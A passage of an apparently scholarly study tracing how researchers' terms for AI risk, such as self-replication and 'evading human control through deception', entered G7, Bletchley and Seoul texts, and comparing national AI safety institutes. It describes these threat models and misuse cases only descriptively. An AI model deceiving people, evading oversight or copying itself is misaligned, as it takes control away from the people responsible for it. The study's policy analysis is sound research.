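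The overall structure matches too, as each of the eight company commitments has a counterpart among the ministers' ten September principles, often in nearly the same words. The companies promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", and the ministers wanted investment in security controls "including cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". The ministers added separate principles on risk management plans and technical standards. By October there was an eleventh action, on personal data and intellectual property, which had come second and third in the survey. The survey therefore influenced the code, but not its list of extreme dangers.

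American officials had said in July that they would "work with allies and partners on a strong international code of conduct". According to the announcement, they had also consulted 20 governments about the company commitments, and 18 of those signed the Bletchley Declaration that November. Eight more companies joined the scheme on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Inflection AI, one of the original seven, welcomed the G7 code on the day it appeared, giving as one reason that it built on the July commitments (*We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*). The company had an interest in presenting its promises as a global standard, but the code's wording supports its claim.

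The G7 leaders added nuclear weapons to the list, a mention of "non-state actors", and a concern that models might train other models. The item on a chain reaction affecting an entire city has no counterpart in the American text, and its awkward English ("an entire domain activity") suggests that somebody translated it or that several delegations wrote it together. So at least one member seems to have thought about large-scale harm in its own terms, though the item is vague about what sort of event would start such a reaction.

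Under the G7 code, organisations "commit to devote attention" to the listed risks, including self-replication, "as appropriate". Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* (2023) called the self-replication item "a tacit endorsement" of the controversial view that AI may threaten humanity as nuclear war does, but a leader could approve this wording while thinking self-replication very unlikely.

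### The papers behind the list

The seven companies' promise to test for self-replication was unusual. Most ChatGPT users in July 2023 had never considered the possibility, and it does not appear in the accounts of what worried the G7 governments. The idea came from AI safety researchers, several of whom worked for those companies.

ARC Evals had already run its replication tests on GPT-4, and OpenAI described them when it released the model in March. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and 20 co-authors, set out a more systematic method. It defined extreme risks by their scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper argued that developers should test whether a model has "dangerous capabilities" and whether it has the *propensity* to use its capabilities for harm. The dangerous capabilities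 included cyberattack, deception, help with acquiring weapons, building new AI systems, and "self-proliferation", which means escaping and spreading by its own efforts.

The White House list two months later covers several of the same subjects, and the G7's addition about models "training other models" is close to the paper's item on building AI systems. The British draft also used the phrase "dangerous capabilities". Negotiators removed the word "dangerous" from the declaration, which took out the clearest sign of where the concept came from.

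*Frontier AI Regulation*, the July paper that researchers had presented to No. 10, is an even closer match. Its examples of dangerous capabilities include "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", and Biden's executive order of 30 October uses nearly the same words. The table shows how the idea moved from the papers into the official texts.

| Date | Text | Wording on control |
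|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | "self-proliferation" |
| July 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" |
| 21 July 2023 | Company commitments | "self-replicate" |
| 16 October 2023 | British draft | "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" |
| 30 October 2023 | US executive order | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
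| 30 October 2023 | G7 code | "self-replicating" |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "unintended issues of control" |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" |

Some of the same people were also involved at different stages. Shevlane's co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and think tanks, and included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the two AI researchers on the advisory board of Britain's Taskforce. Jade Leung, Divya Siddarth and Jess Whittlestone co-wrote both papers. No such list of names is available for the officials who drafted the American texts, so the evidence for a connection there is the wording.

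There is an innocent explanation for the companies' part in this. In 2023 hardly anyone outside the laboratories had worked on testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, so a government that wanted a list of things to test for would have been directed to these researchers whatever their employers' motives. Meta also accepted the self-replication item, although its leaders had not signed the extinction statement and its chief scientist publicly mocked such fears. That would be odd if the item were meant to hype certain companies' products, but Meta may simply have thought the promise committed it to little.

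A government that adopted the list was relying on the judgement of perhaps a few dozen researchers, who had read each other's work and often written it together. The list recorded what they thought worth checking, and no test had yet shown that any model could replicate itself.

### Did one text copy the other?

The G7 code appeared two days before the Bletchley Declaration. All seven G7 governments attended the British summit, so their officials had the British draft while they were finishing the code and could easily have copied wording from one to the other. The G7 leaders also looked ahead to the summit in the statement that accompanied the code.

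The Bletchley Declaration and the G7 code of conduct show little sign of shared wording. The words "catastrophic", "frontier" and "alignment" do not appear in the code. Its drafters adapted company commitments that refer to "frontier AI systems", but the G7 leaders preferred "advanced". The declaration does not mention nuclear weapons or self-replication, and it names "cybersecurity and biotechnology" only as areas of special concern. Its one clear reference to the G7 is a remark that cooperation on "common principles and codes of conduct" could be relevant.

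More probably, both texts drew on the research on dangerous capabilities, which reached the G7 through the American company commitments and Britain through its advisers, its partners and the papers they wrote. This is a reconstruction from published texts, and emails between the two sets of officials could easily complicate it.

A run of 27 identical words establishes that one text descends from another or that both descend from a third. A single shared word such as "biotechnology" establishes nothing, because anyone who worries about misuse of AI will eventually think of biology. The match between *Frontier AI Regulation* and the executive order falls between these cases. At eight or nine distinctive words, it is too long to be a coincidence, but the paper might have taken the phrase from an earlier policy draft that nobody has published. Publication dates don't settle which text came first,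 because either may have circulated privately for months beforehand.

Proof that a government copied its wording would not show that it also copied its beliefs. Diplomats reuse language because other governments have already cleared it, and even an official who agreed with every item on the American list would have saved time by pasting it. Having to reword the item on self-replication would not have made the G7's lawyers think harder about it. A government can also rephrase an idea that it took entirely from somebody else. Readers who had only the signed declaration would have missed its connection with the research on dangerous capabilities, because the telltale word was no longer in the text.

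The wording is more useful when compared with what governments thought shortly before. In the summer, the OECD apparently found that G7 members did not rank weapons and loss of control at the top. If they had, we could read the code as their own concern in convenient American phrases. The extreme items entered the G7's text between 7 September and 30 October, almost verbatim from a document that the United States had promised to internationalise. Unless several governments independently changed their priorities in those weeks, cue-taking or deference to Washington is the better explanation for this part of the code.

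### The phrases at Seoul

At their meeting in Seoul in May 2024, ministers returned to the researchers' vocabulary. The Bletchley signatories had written about "unintended issues of control", but the ministers warned of a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Shevlane and his co-authors had drawn the same distinction a year earlier, between having a dangerous ability and being inclined to use it. The ministers listed manipulation, deception and "autonomous replication and adaptation" as ways a model might evade oversight. ARC Evals, later renamed METR, had introduced the last phrase in 2023 as a technical term for a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and adjust to new conditions.

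A technical term had thus spread from a small testing group to the ministers of 27 countries in less than a year. It is hard to attribute this to one network's influence alone. The ministers had the interim scientific report, which experts from many countries had advised on and which recorded disagreement about loss of control. Some governments had also begun testing models. A term can spread because it is useful, as "greenhouse gas" did, and by May 2024 delegations had more ways to find out what this one meant than they would have had at Bletchley.

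The clause on weapons has a different origin. The ministers were concerned about models that could help "non-state actors" to develop or use chemical or biological weapons "as well as their means of delivery". The UN Security Council used nearly identical terms in Resolution 1540, which in 2004 required every state to keep such weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. Somebody with experience of disarmament had rewritten a worry about AI in the established language of arms control. This suggests that foreign ministries did some work on the clause, but on the law on weapons rather than on whether AI makes them easier to build.

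At Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would become "intolerable", and not to deploy models beyond those thresholds. Brookings notes that neither the White House commitments nor the G7 code contains anything comparable. One of the companies was China's Zhipu AI, whose participation Brookings interpreted as a trial balloon by Beijing. China's government did not sign the leaders' declaration, so for a time Zhipu was committed to more on severe risk than its own government was.

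The G7's version of the list also continued to circulate. In 2024 the OECD turned the code into a questionnaire for companies, the *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), which repeats the item on models making copies of themselves or training other models. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, 17 organisations, most of them technology firms, published the first reports under the scheme on 22 April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had all accepted the original American list in July 2023, before the G7 adopted its version. Their answers on self-replication were therefore not responses to a danger that the G7 governments had identified first.

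## Did states found AI safety institutes because they needed them or because others had them?

Unlike signing a declaration, founding an AI safety institute takes staff, money and a host ministry, so the institutes are better evidence of why governments acted than the joint texts are.

Three think-tank reports compared the institutes in autumn 2024, when most were only months old: *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) and CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) covers the newer bodies in China, France and India, and *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) covers the German one.

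### Who founded what

The table dates each institute from the government's first public commitment, which is easier to determine than the day the institute opened. Canada and South Korea, for example, announced their plans in the spring of 2024 and opened their institutes that November.

| Government | Committed | Body and host | Mandate | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | AI Safety Institute, in the science and technology department | Test advanced models, do safety research | Dozens of researchers; about £50 million a year |
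| United States | November 2023 | AI Safety Institute, in the standards agency NIST | Tests, guidance, standards | About a dozen staff; $10 million for 2024–25 |
| European Union | Early 2024 | AI Office, in the European Commission | Enforce the AI Act, evaluate general-purpose models | About 50 people planned for its safety unit; €46.5 million to set up the whole office |
| Japan | February 2024 | AI Safety Institute, in a technology promotion agency | Study evaluation methods, develop standards | Unclear |
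| Canada | April 2024 | AI Safety Institute, spread over existing bodies | Evaluations | C$50 million over five years |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | Research and testing | S$50 million in 2022, before it became the safety institute |
| South Korea | May 2024 | AI Safety Institute, in the electronics research institute ETRI | Still setting priorities in late 2024 | Still hiring in late 2024 |
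| France | January 2025 | INESIA, a network of existing bodies | Evaluation and security | Unclear |
| India | January 2025 | A network of existing bodies | Safety, as part of the national AI mission | Unclear |
| China | February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing bodies | Represent China abroad, advise the government | Unclear |
| Germany | June 2026 | A "virtual" institute drawing on the cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency | Scientific advice on advanced models | Unsettled |

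Kenya and Australia joined the international network of institutes in 2024, though CSIS noted that neither had clearly said whether it would set up its own. Australia announced its institute in November 2025. The British and American institutes are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### How alike are they?

Araujo and colleagues suggested that the safety institute may be the first model of AI governance that different governments have adopted "in a similarly shaped way". They called the British, American and Japanese institutes the first wave. All three are government bodies with technical staff, a remit limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no power to regulate companies.

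The first-wave institutes also have the same three functions: research, standards, and cooperation with other governments and with industry. Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, are central to all three. Their results inform research, provide a basis for standards, and give governments something specific to share.

Some of this similarity comes from how the study grouped its cases. Araujo and colleagues looked at seven jurisdictions and put the three most alike into the first wave. Of the other four, the EU AI Office regulates a whole market, Singapore gave the job to an existing body, France combined innovation with safety, and Canada had published too little to judge. They did not address why governments founded the institutes.

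Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, and All Tech Is Human, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, repeat the finding, but both took it from the first-wave study, so the judgement still rests on one study.

CSIS checked every network member's public statements against a list of nine functions. Most members planned to perform the same seven, from testing models to promoting safety guidelines abroad, and only the EU had a regulatory role. But these were stated plans, and a function such as "publishing AI safety standards and guidelines" would fit almost any technical agency. The name, the list of tasks and the rule against regulating had spread widely, but governments often applied them to organisations they already had.

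### Did need predict the founders?

The usual explanation, given by Variengien and Martinet (2024) in *AI Safety Institutes*, is that governments founded the institutes because they needed to keep up with fast-moving models. If so, the governments with the greatest need should have acted first. Finnemore tested the same kind of prediction for national science bodies and found that promotion by UNESCO explained their founding dates better than need did.

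Whether a country had a frontier AI company is a poor predictor of when it founded an institute. The United States, which has most of these companies, was one of the first two founders, but China followed 15 months later despite having the second-strongest industry. Japan and Singapore founded institutes early without any such company. The United Arab Emirates had trained Falcon, one of the strongest openly available models of 2023, but is not in the network.

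Britain's place in this comparison depends on whether Google DeepMind, which works in London but belongs to an American company, counts as British. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes Britain as home to no major AI developer. With ten cases, classifying one country differently can change the result.

Heavy use of AI is little better at explaining which states founded institutes, since Germany and Italy are large economies and neither had one by February 2025. Earlier work on AI risk is the best explanation. Britain's Taskforce had been hiring since spring 2023, the American standards agency had published a framework for managing AI risk that January, and the EU had been designing an AI regulator since 2021. CFG traced Singapore's approach to a model from 2019. An agency that already works on a subject is the obvious place to put a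 new task. But in 2021 China's science ministry had called for AI to stay under human control, so earlier concern did not guarantee an early institute.

Summit attendance looks like a stronger predictor. All ten governments that had founded an institute by February 2025 had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. But 19 other countries that endorsed it had not founded one, and Britain presumably chose its guests partly for their importance in AI, so attendance is also a rough measure of need.

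The Seoul Statement of Intent tied countries more closely than the Bletchley Declaration did. Ten countries and the EU agreed to it on 21 May 2024, promising to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Nine months later, seven of the ten countries had founded an institute or committed to one, compared with two of the 18 Bletchley countries that had not signed the Seoul statement.

That comparison is misleading, because most of the seven had moved before the statement could influence them. Britain, the United States and Japan already had institutes, Canada had promised the money in April, and Singapore and South Korea announced theirs in the same month as the statement. Of the four remaining signatories, only France acted within nine months. A single country could erase the difference between one in four signatories and two in 18 non-signatories. Australia and Germany acted later, leaving Italy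 as the only one of the four that had not.

| Period | New founders | Total |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | United Kingdom, United States | 2 |
| First half of 2024 | EU, Japan, Canada, Singapore, South Korea | 7 |
| Second half of 2024 | None | 7 |
| First half of 2025 | France, India, China | 10 |
| Second half of 2025 | Australia | 11 |
| First half of 2026 | Germany | 12 |

The number of founders rises quickly and then more slowly, as in a diffusion wave, but the shape depends on how we date a few institutes. Singapore's centre had existed since June 2022, and two French research bodies announced a national evaluation programme in May 2024. Those dates give eight founders by mid-2024. Independent decisions could also produce such a curve.

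The dates cluster around the summits. Eight of the first ten commitments came in the month of a summit or the month before. Those months make up five of the 16 between November 2023 and February 2025, so about three commitments would have fallen in them by chance. But ministers like to have something to announce at a summit, so the pattern is better evidence of when governments announced their commitments than of when or why they decided to make them. Choosing the window after seeing the dates also makes the pattern look stronger than it is.

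### Imitation, pressure and shared staff

DiMaggio and Powell's three processes leave different traces, so we can look for each. Imitation of Britain has the most direct support. According to Araujo and colleagues, observers usually credit Britain with the idea, and the process that led to Bletchley heavily influenced the whole first wave of institutes. Pralle and colleagues reported that the German institute draws inspiration from the British one. The United States announced its institute at the same summit as Britain, so it could have copied Britain's plan, but not because the British institute had already succeeded.

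Governments seem to have copied the British institute's name and tasks more readily than the features CFG thought made it work. Britain built a new organisation that could hire quickly and operate like a start-up. The American institute recruited the safety researcher Paul Christiano 74 days into its setup. The EU AI Office, which grew out of existing structures, still had neither a head of its safety unit nor a chief scientist after 104 days.

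A government can adopt a name quickly, but changing civil-service pay rules takes much longer. Pralle and colleagues raised the possibility of setting up the German institute as a federally owned company, partly because this might give it more flexibility.

The evidence that pressure led states to found institutes is weaker. According to Pralle and colleagues, Germany's decision of 8 June 2026 implements its commitment under the Seoul statement. The Australian Department of Industry also tied the network's work to that statement. But the statement is voluntary, CSIS noted that it sets no specific goals, and Germany took two years to act on it. States also did not need an institute to join the network, as Kenya became a member without one. Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become members.

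The network gave governments a reason to designate a body to represent them. CFG reported that the European Commission gave the AI Office its safety-institute duties when the network was announced, although the office's original task was to carry out the AI Act. CFG concluded that the office "is not an AI Safety Institute". Singapore designated its existing centre as its safety institute in the month of the Seoul summit. These cases resemble Meyer and colleagues' thought experiment, in which an island acquires the usual ministries because other states have them.

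Rivalry also played some part. CFG thought that each country's wish to shape international rules had encouraged others to found institutes. In an October 2024 letter, companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI urged the US Congress to put the American institute into law. One reason they gave was that "other nations around the world are establishing their own AI Safety Institutes". CSIS quoted the letter in a report that Microsoft helped to fund, and also argued that the network of institutes could extend American leadership. The companies may have wanted voluntary tests instead of binding rules, but they evidently expected Congress to care that other countries had institutes.

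Shared staff and training closely connect Britain and the United States. Christiano sat on the advisory board of Britain's Taskforce before he joined the American institute, and both institutes hired from the same small circle of safety researchers. There is little sign of such a link with Japan or India.

Common professional standards mostly came after the institutes existed. In ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the network's mission statement, members agreed to work towards "technical alignment" on research, testing and guidance. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced in December 2025 that members had renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator.

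The members finished their first joint guidance on evaluations only in 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AISI. In October 2026 Britain and Canada were still only "exploring staff exchanges", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). These ties may make the institutes more alike in future, but they came too late to explain why governments founded the institutes in 2023 and 2024.

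### China's counterpart

China is the best-documented case of the idea crossing a political divide. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and reviewed hundreds of Chinese media and party documents. (One of them, Oliver Guest, also co-wrote the first-wave study, so the two accounts are not fully independent.)

Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s, and several signed the extinction statement of May 2023. After Britain and the United States announced their institutes, a group well connected to foreign researchers and the Chinese government began to want a Chinese one. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in reply to the American physicist Max Tegmark. The following month, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without saying which risks it meant.

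Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to bid for the role. They ended up in a coalition centred on Tsinghua University, so the government did not have to choose between them. The coalition, called the China AI Safety and Development Association, debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. A document presented there referred to other countries' institutes and listed their purposes as evaluation, research and standard-setting, a list that closely matches the British institute's founding plan.

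The association does not appear to test models itself, although some of its members do. So far it has mainly represented China in conversations with other institutes. Its leaders have credibly claimed the government's support, but the exact relationship is unclear. Singer and colleagues thought the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, while the experts involved seemed sincerely worried about catastrophe. Either motive could have led to the same body, but only the experts' motive involves a belief about the risk.

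China's association has kept the original concern with catastrophic risk but does no tests of its own. By contrast, France and India announced their institutes in January 2025 without discussing the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. Founding an institute is therefore poor evidence that a government believes in catastrophic risk.

### Do the institutes do what they were founded for?

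A gap between an institute's formal role and its actual work would be a sign that its government founded it for appearance. The table compares six bodies as of autumn 2024.

| Body | Approximate money | Access to models | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £50 million a year | Voluntary, sometimes before release | Test results and a testing toolkit |
| United States | $10 million a year | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Plans and draft guidance, but no account of its tests |
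| European Union | €46.5 million to set up the office | Legal powers under the AI Act | Codes of practice under way |
| Singapore | S$50 million to set up the centre | Had tested a frontier model | A testing toolkit |
| Japan | Unclear | Unclear | Guidance for business |
| Canada | C$10 million a year | Unclear | None yet |

The British institute's budget is uncertain. Araujo and colleagues put it at £100 million until 2030, which would be about £14 million a year, while sources told CSIS it was about £50 million a year. The difference arises because, according to CFG, the £100 million or more was only the initial investment, and the government also promised to maintain the 2024–25 level of funding until 2030.

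On the CSIS figure, Britain was spending about six and a half times as much as the United States, with an economy an eighth of the size. If spending followed need, the United States, which had most of the frontier companies, should not have been so far behind. But Congress controls the American budget, and the administration had asked for another $47.7 million for the institute and related work. The small budget may therefore reflect opposition in Congress rather than a lack of conviction in the administration.

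By October 2024, only Britain had published substantial evaluations, according to Araujo and colleagues. This was not necessarily decoupling, because most of the other institutes were months old and some had never promised to test models. Japan's had said it would not do research and development, and planned to use other institutes' evaluations. An institute with a small mandate is not decoupled just because it does little. The EU AI Office is a better candidate, since it had taken on an institute's duties without the senior scientists to perform them.

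Later evidence is incomplete. Singapore's, Canada's and France's institutes all published papers on evaluation methods in 2026, so they are doing technical work, though writing such papers doesn't require access to any model. In October 2026, Britain promised its institute another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). No comparable recent figures are available for most of the others. If the signatories of the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, as they promised, the institutes will be much easier to compare.

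Funding doesn't guarantee an institute access to AI models. Britain's institute still depends on voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 it published a letter reporting that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express cited reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was finished. In October the British minister for AI said that testing of the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was under way, but he did not name them all. An institute could lose most of its purpose this way even if the government that founded it was sincere.

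### The case for learning

Governments may also have copied the institutes because the approach made sense. People who can test frontier models are scarce, and CSIS reported that the more established institutes had only about 20 to 30 staff each. Suppose five countries have ten testers each, and testing a model takes ten people in each of five fields, such as biology and cyberattack. Each country could cover only one field alone, but together they could cover all five. Japan's plan to reuse other institutes' evaluations is sensible on this view.

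Some governments also changed the model to suit their own priorities. Carnegie Endowment (2024) based its case for an Indian institute on India's own policy, which makes safety one of the pillars of the national AI mission. Araujo and colleagues noted Indian interest in AI's effects on health, education and agriculture. Germany wants its institute to assess the opportunities as well as the risks of advanced models, and to share security findings with business and civil society. A government that only wanted to look modern would have had less reason to make such changes. But the changes could also come from giving a fashionable name to work a government already planned to do, as Singapore and the EU partly did.

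The early founders had hardly any results to learn from. Japan committed to an institute three months after Bletchley, and by the Seoul summit the British institute had only just published its first substantial test results. Germany is the most plausible case of a state learning from others, because it could look back on two and a half years of British work. Its National Security Council made the decision in June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face breach came to light, so the breach can't have prompted it. The council seems to have been responding mainly to a domestic need, the cybersecurity problems that advanced models pose for Germany.

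Germany could have learned from Britain that a government can hire capable testers and persuade companies to give them access. That would have taught it how to run an institute, but to learn anything about the danger, it would have had to read the test results.

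## Which governments assessed the risk for themselves?

In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's early 2024 response to the consultation on its white paper, ministers claimed that theirs had been the first government in the world "to formally publish our assessment" of what advanced AI could do and what risks it posed. Officials had released that assessment in the last week of October 2023. If the claim is right, no government had published one when Britain sent out its draft declaration on 16 October, and the other 28 authorities probably still had none of their own when they agreed to the final text on 1 November.

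Britain had an interest in having been first, and a government can study a risk without publishing anything. But outsiders can check who wrote a published paper, what evidence the writers used, and whether any of its conclusions were awkward for the ministers who wanted it.

### Britain's papers of October 2023

The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists three papers. Officials wrote the main one, *Frontier AI*, as a discussion paper for the summit and noted that it did not represent government policy. They reviewed published research, citing it in more than 270 footnotes, but ran no tests. Eight outside experts commented on the work. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, also sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. A third, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, is known for criticising inflated claims about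 AI.

The officials reasoned that an AI system could actively reduce human control only if it was disposed to do so and could overcome people's countermeasures. They cited laboratory cases of systems pursuing goals their designers never intended as evidence of disposition. They also cited early signs of ability, such as a study in which 1,500 people wrote with an opinionated AI assistant and moved towards its opinion. They said no existing system could copy itself and survive online, although some could do some of the tasks involved. They concluded that catastrophe through loss of control "remains a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

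They also wrote that many experts feared a permanent and catastrophic loss of control. In a footnote, they name Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, one of whom was also reviewing the paper, and quote the extinction statement of May 2023, noting that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it. This is good evidence of what experts feared, but not of whether they were right.

In the published extracts of the leaked draft declaration, British officials warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". They used nearly the same words in the discussion paper, but attributed the fear to "some experts" and added that "this is contested". Whichever text came first, the draft meant for other governments to sign lacked this qualification, at least in the published extracts.

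The Government Office for Science produced the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), reading the literature and consulting experts between April and September 2023. It began this work before Sunak met the heads of the AI companies in May and finished after he had announced the summit. The acknowledgements list 50 people, nine of whom worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. They include Hinton, as well as academics such as Michael Wooldridge and Jack Stilgoe, who had publicly doubted that existential risk deserved so much attention.

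The staff were wary of some of these sources. They noted that many experts who predicted human-level AI in the near future had a commercial interest in it, and wrote that the companies' incentives were "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures". The day after the paper came out, Sunak based his case at the Royal Society partly on the developers' own warnings of the risks. Civil servants who were only supplying arguments for the summit would hardly have included the sentence about incentives, so it is good evidence that they were thinking for themselves.

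They concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, but that many experts thought it very unlikely. A system would have to gain control of something important, such as weapons or the financial system, and then defeat people's attempts to stop it. Governments sensibly ignore many dangers that they cannot rule out. But this conclusion was enough to support the Bletchley sentence, in which the signatories affirmed only a "potential" for catastrophic harm and left out many experts' view of the odds.

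The odds those experts had in mind are also unclear. In the summary, the staff wrote that many experts saw an existential threat as "highly unlikely". British intelligence analysts use a standard scale, printed in one of the companion papers, on which "highly unlikely" means a chance of 10 to 20 percent. Even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be alarming. The staff probably meant the words in their everyday sense, because elsewhere they wrote of a "very low likelihood", but a foreign delegate reading the papers together could not have been sure.

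The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is the companion paper with the scale. It drew partly on intelligence assessments, which campaigners and companies lacked. It predicts that AI will make existing threats such as fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation faster and larger, more than create new ones. It says AI could help violent groups gather knowledge about chemical and biological weapons, but that the need for physical supplies would "almost certainly" still impede sophisticated attacks. It does not discuss loss of control or use the word "catastrophic". It lists "disproportionate public anxiety" as a danger, because such anxiety might stop people from using a beneficial technology.

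This does not contradict the declaration, since the analysts looked only as far as 2025 and the signatories were also writing about later models. The short horizon made the analysts' forecasts easy to check. For example, they forecast that AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025, which narrowly proved correct. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model for 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign, with people making a few important decisions.

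The Government Office for Science also published five future scenarios in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report (Annex C)*. It consulted more than 70 experts and left out any largely benign scenario, because most of the experts thought governments would have to intervene to get a good result. The omission makes sense in an exercise meant to test policies, but a minister who skimmed the scenarios might have concluded that nobody expected things to go well.

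Britain therefore assessed the risk, by reviewing other people's work and asking a fairly wide range of experts. Its officials expressed more doubt in their papers than there was in the accompanying speeches. But the papers came after the government had adopted its position in June, so they can't have been the reason for it.

### What the other signatories had published

Several other signatories had published official papers on generative AI by November 2023, mostly about more immediate dangers. Australia's learned academies wrote one for the government's science advisers in March. In May, Germany's cybersecurity office wrote about the security of language models, and Japan's AI Strategy Council listed concerns such as leaks, crime, disinformation and copyright. In June, Singapore's media regulator published a paper with the company Aicadium that named six risks, including factual mistakes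 and bias. A French national ethics committee gave its opinion on generative AI at the end of the month.

Europol, the EU's police agency, came closest to testing a model. In early 2023 it held workshops in which its own specialists explored how criminals might misuse ChatGPT. Their report covered fraud, impersonation and cybercrime.

These papers fit what the G7 governments told the OECD that summer, when they ranked disinformation and copyright far above anything like catastrophe. The papers are weaker evidence of what the same governments thought about extreme risk, because they were about tools already in use, and a cybersecurity office deciding whether ministries can safely use a chatbot has no reason to discuss human extinction.

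The best evidence on the poorer signatories dates from July 2026, when a scientific panel set up by the United Nations reported that most countries "lack the technical expertise" to assess the most capable models, according to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. Countries can only have had less expertise in 2023. Britain chose its guests partly for their importance in AI, so the Bletchley countries were probably better equipped than average. But a country such as Rwanda had no frontier laboratory and, unless it saw an early copy, had about a week to read the discussion paper before it signed.

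### Second opinions in 2024 and 2025

The first thorough review of Britain's position came from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which published *Large language models and generative AI* in February 2024 after hearing about 40 witnesses. The committee defined a catastrophe as an event causing thousands of deaths in the United Kingdom and tens of billions of pounds in damage, and judged that one was unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out. It considered existential risks almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly unlikely to within ten. It also told the government that it had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety.

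The committee ran no tests either, and it heard from many of the same companies and academics as the government. But the Lords specified a period and a scale for the risk they were judging, which the governments at Bletchley never did. The Lords' three-year period ends in February 2027, and no AI-caused disaster of that size had occurred by autumn 2026. This supports their judgement only modestly, because a government that put the chance at 5 percent over three years would also have expected no such disaster.

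France's prime minister appointed a commission on AI in September 2023, shortly before her government endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Its chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who led the board of the École Normale Supérieure. In *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, published in March 2024, the commission urged the country neither to demonise AI nor to idealise it. Its recommendations were mostly about investment, skills and access to data.

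The commission's members leaned towards scepticism about catastrophic risk, unlike the British Taskforce's. The commission included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of extinction fears, and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral. Both worked for companies that released models openly and stood to lose from strict rules on powerful models. If critics are right to ask who funded the worried researchers around Downing Street, they should also ask about the commercial interests of the commission's members. Bouverot later became President Macron's envoy for the Paris summit, whose closing statement contained nothing about catastrophe.

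The most alarming report came from the United States. In autumn 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, the State Department hired Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs officials on AI. Gladstone talked to more than 200 people, including staff at the leading AI companies. Its *Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI*, published in March 2024, warned that advanced AI could in the worst case pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species" and proposed making it illegal to train models with more than a set amount of computing power.

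The State Department did not adopt the report as its own view, so we can't treat it as the government's conclusion. It also rests mostly on conversations. But it does show that somebody in the department was interested in extreme risk before GPT-4, the extinction statement or Britain's plans for a summit, which is evidence against the idea that American officials took the whole concern from London.

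Congress had shown a similar interest in December 2022, when it ordered a study of the largest threats to civilisation. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by Henry Willis and colleagues, came out in October 2024 and, unusually, covered AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. RAND's researchers thought AI could largely make the other man-made dangers worse, and stressed how uncertain any estimate was. RAND had received large grants from Open Philanthropy for other work on AI, so it was not wholly separate from the network that critics described in London.

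China set out its official view in the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national committee on cybersecurity standards published in September 2024, ten months after China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. A second version followed a year later. The first version lists the danger that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, replicate and try to seize control from people. The second covers loss of control and weapons at greater length. Both versions classify risks and recommend responses, but neither presents experiments or estimates.

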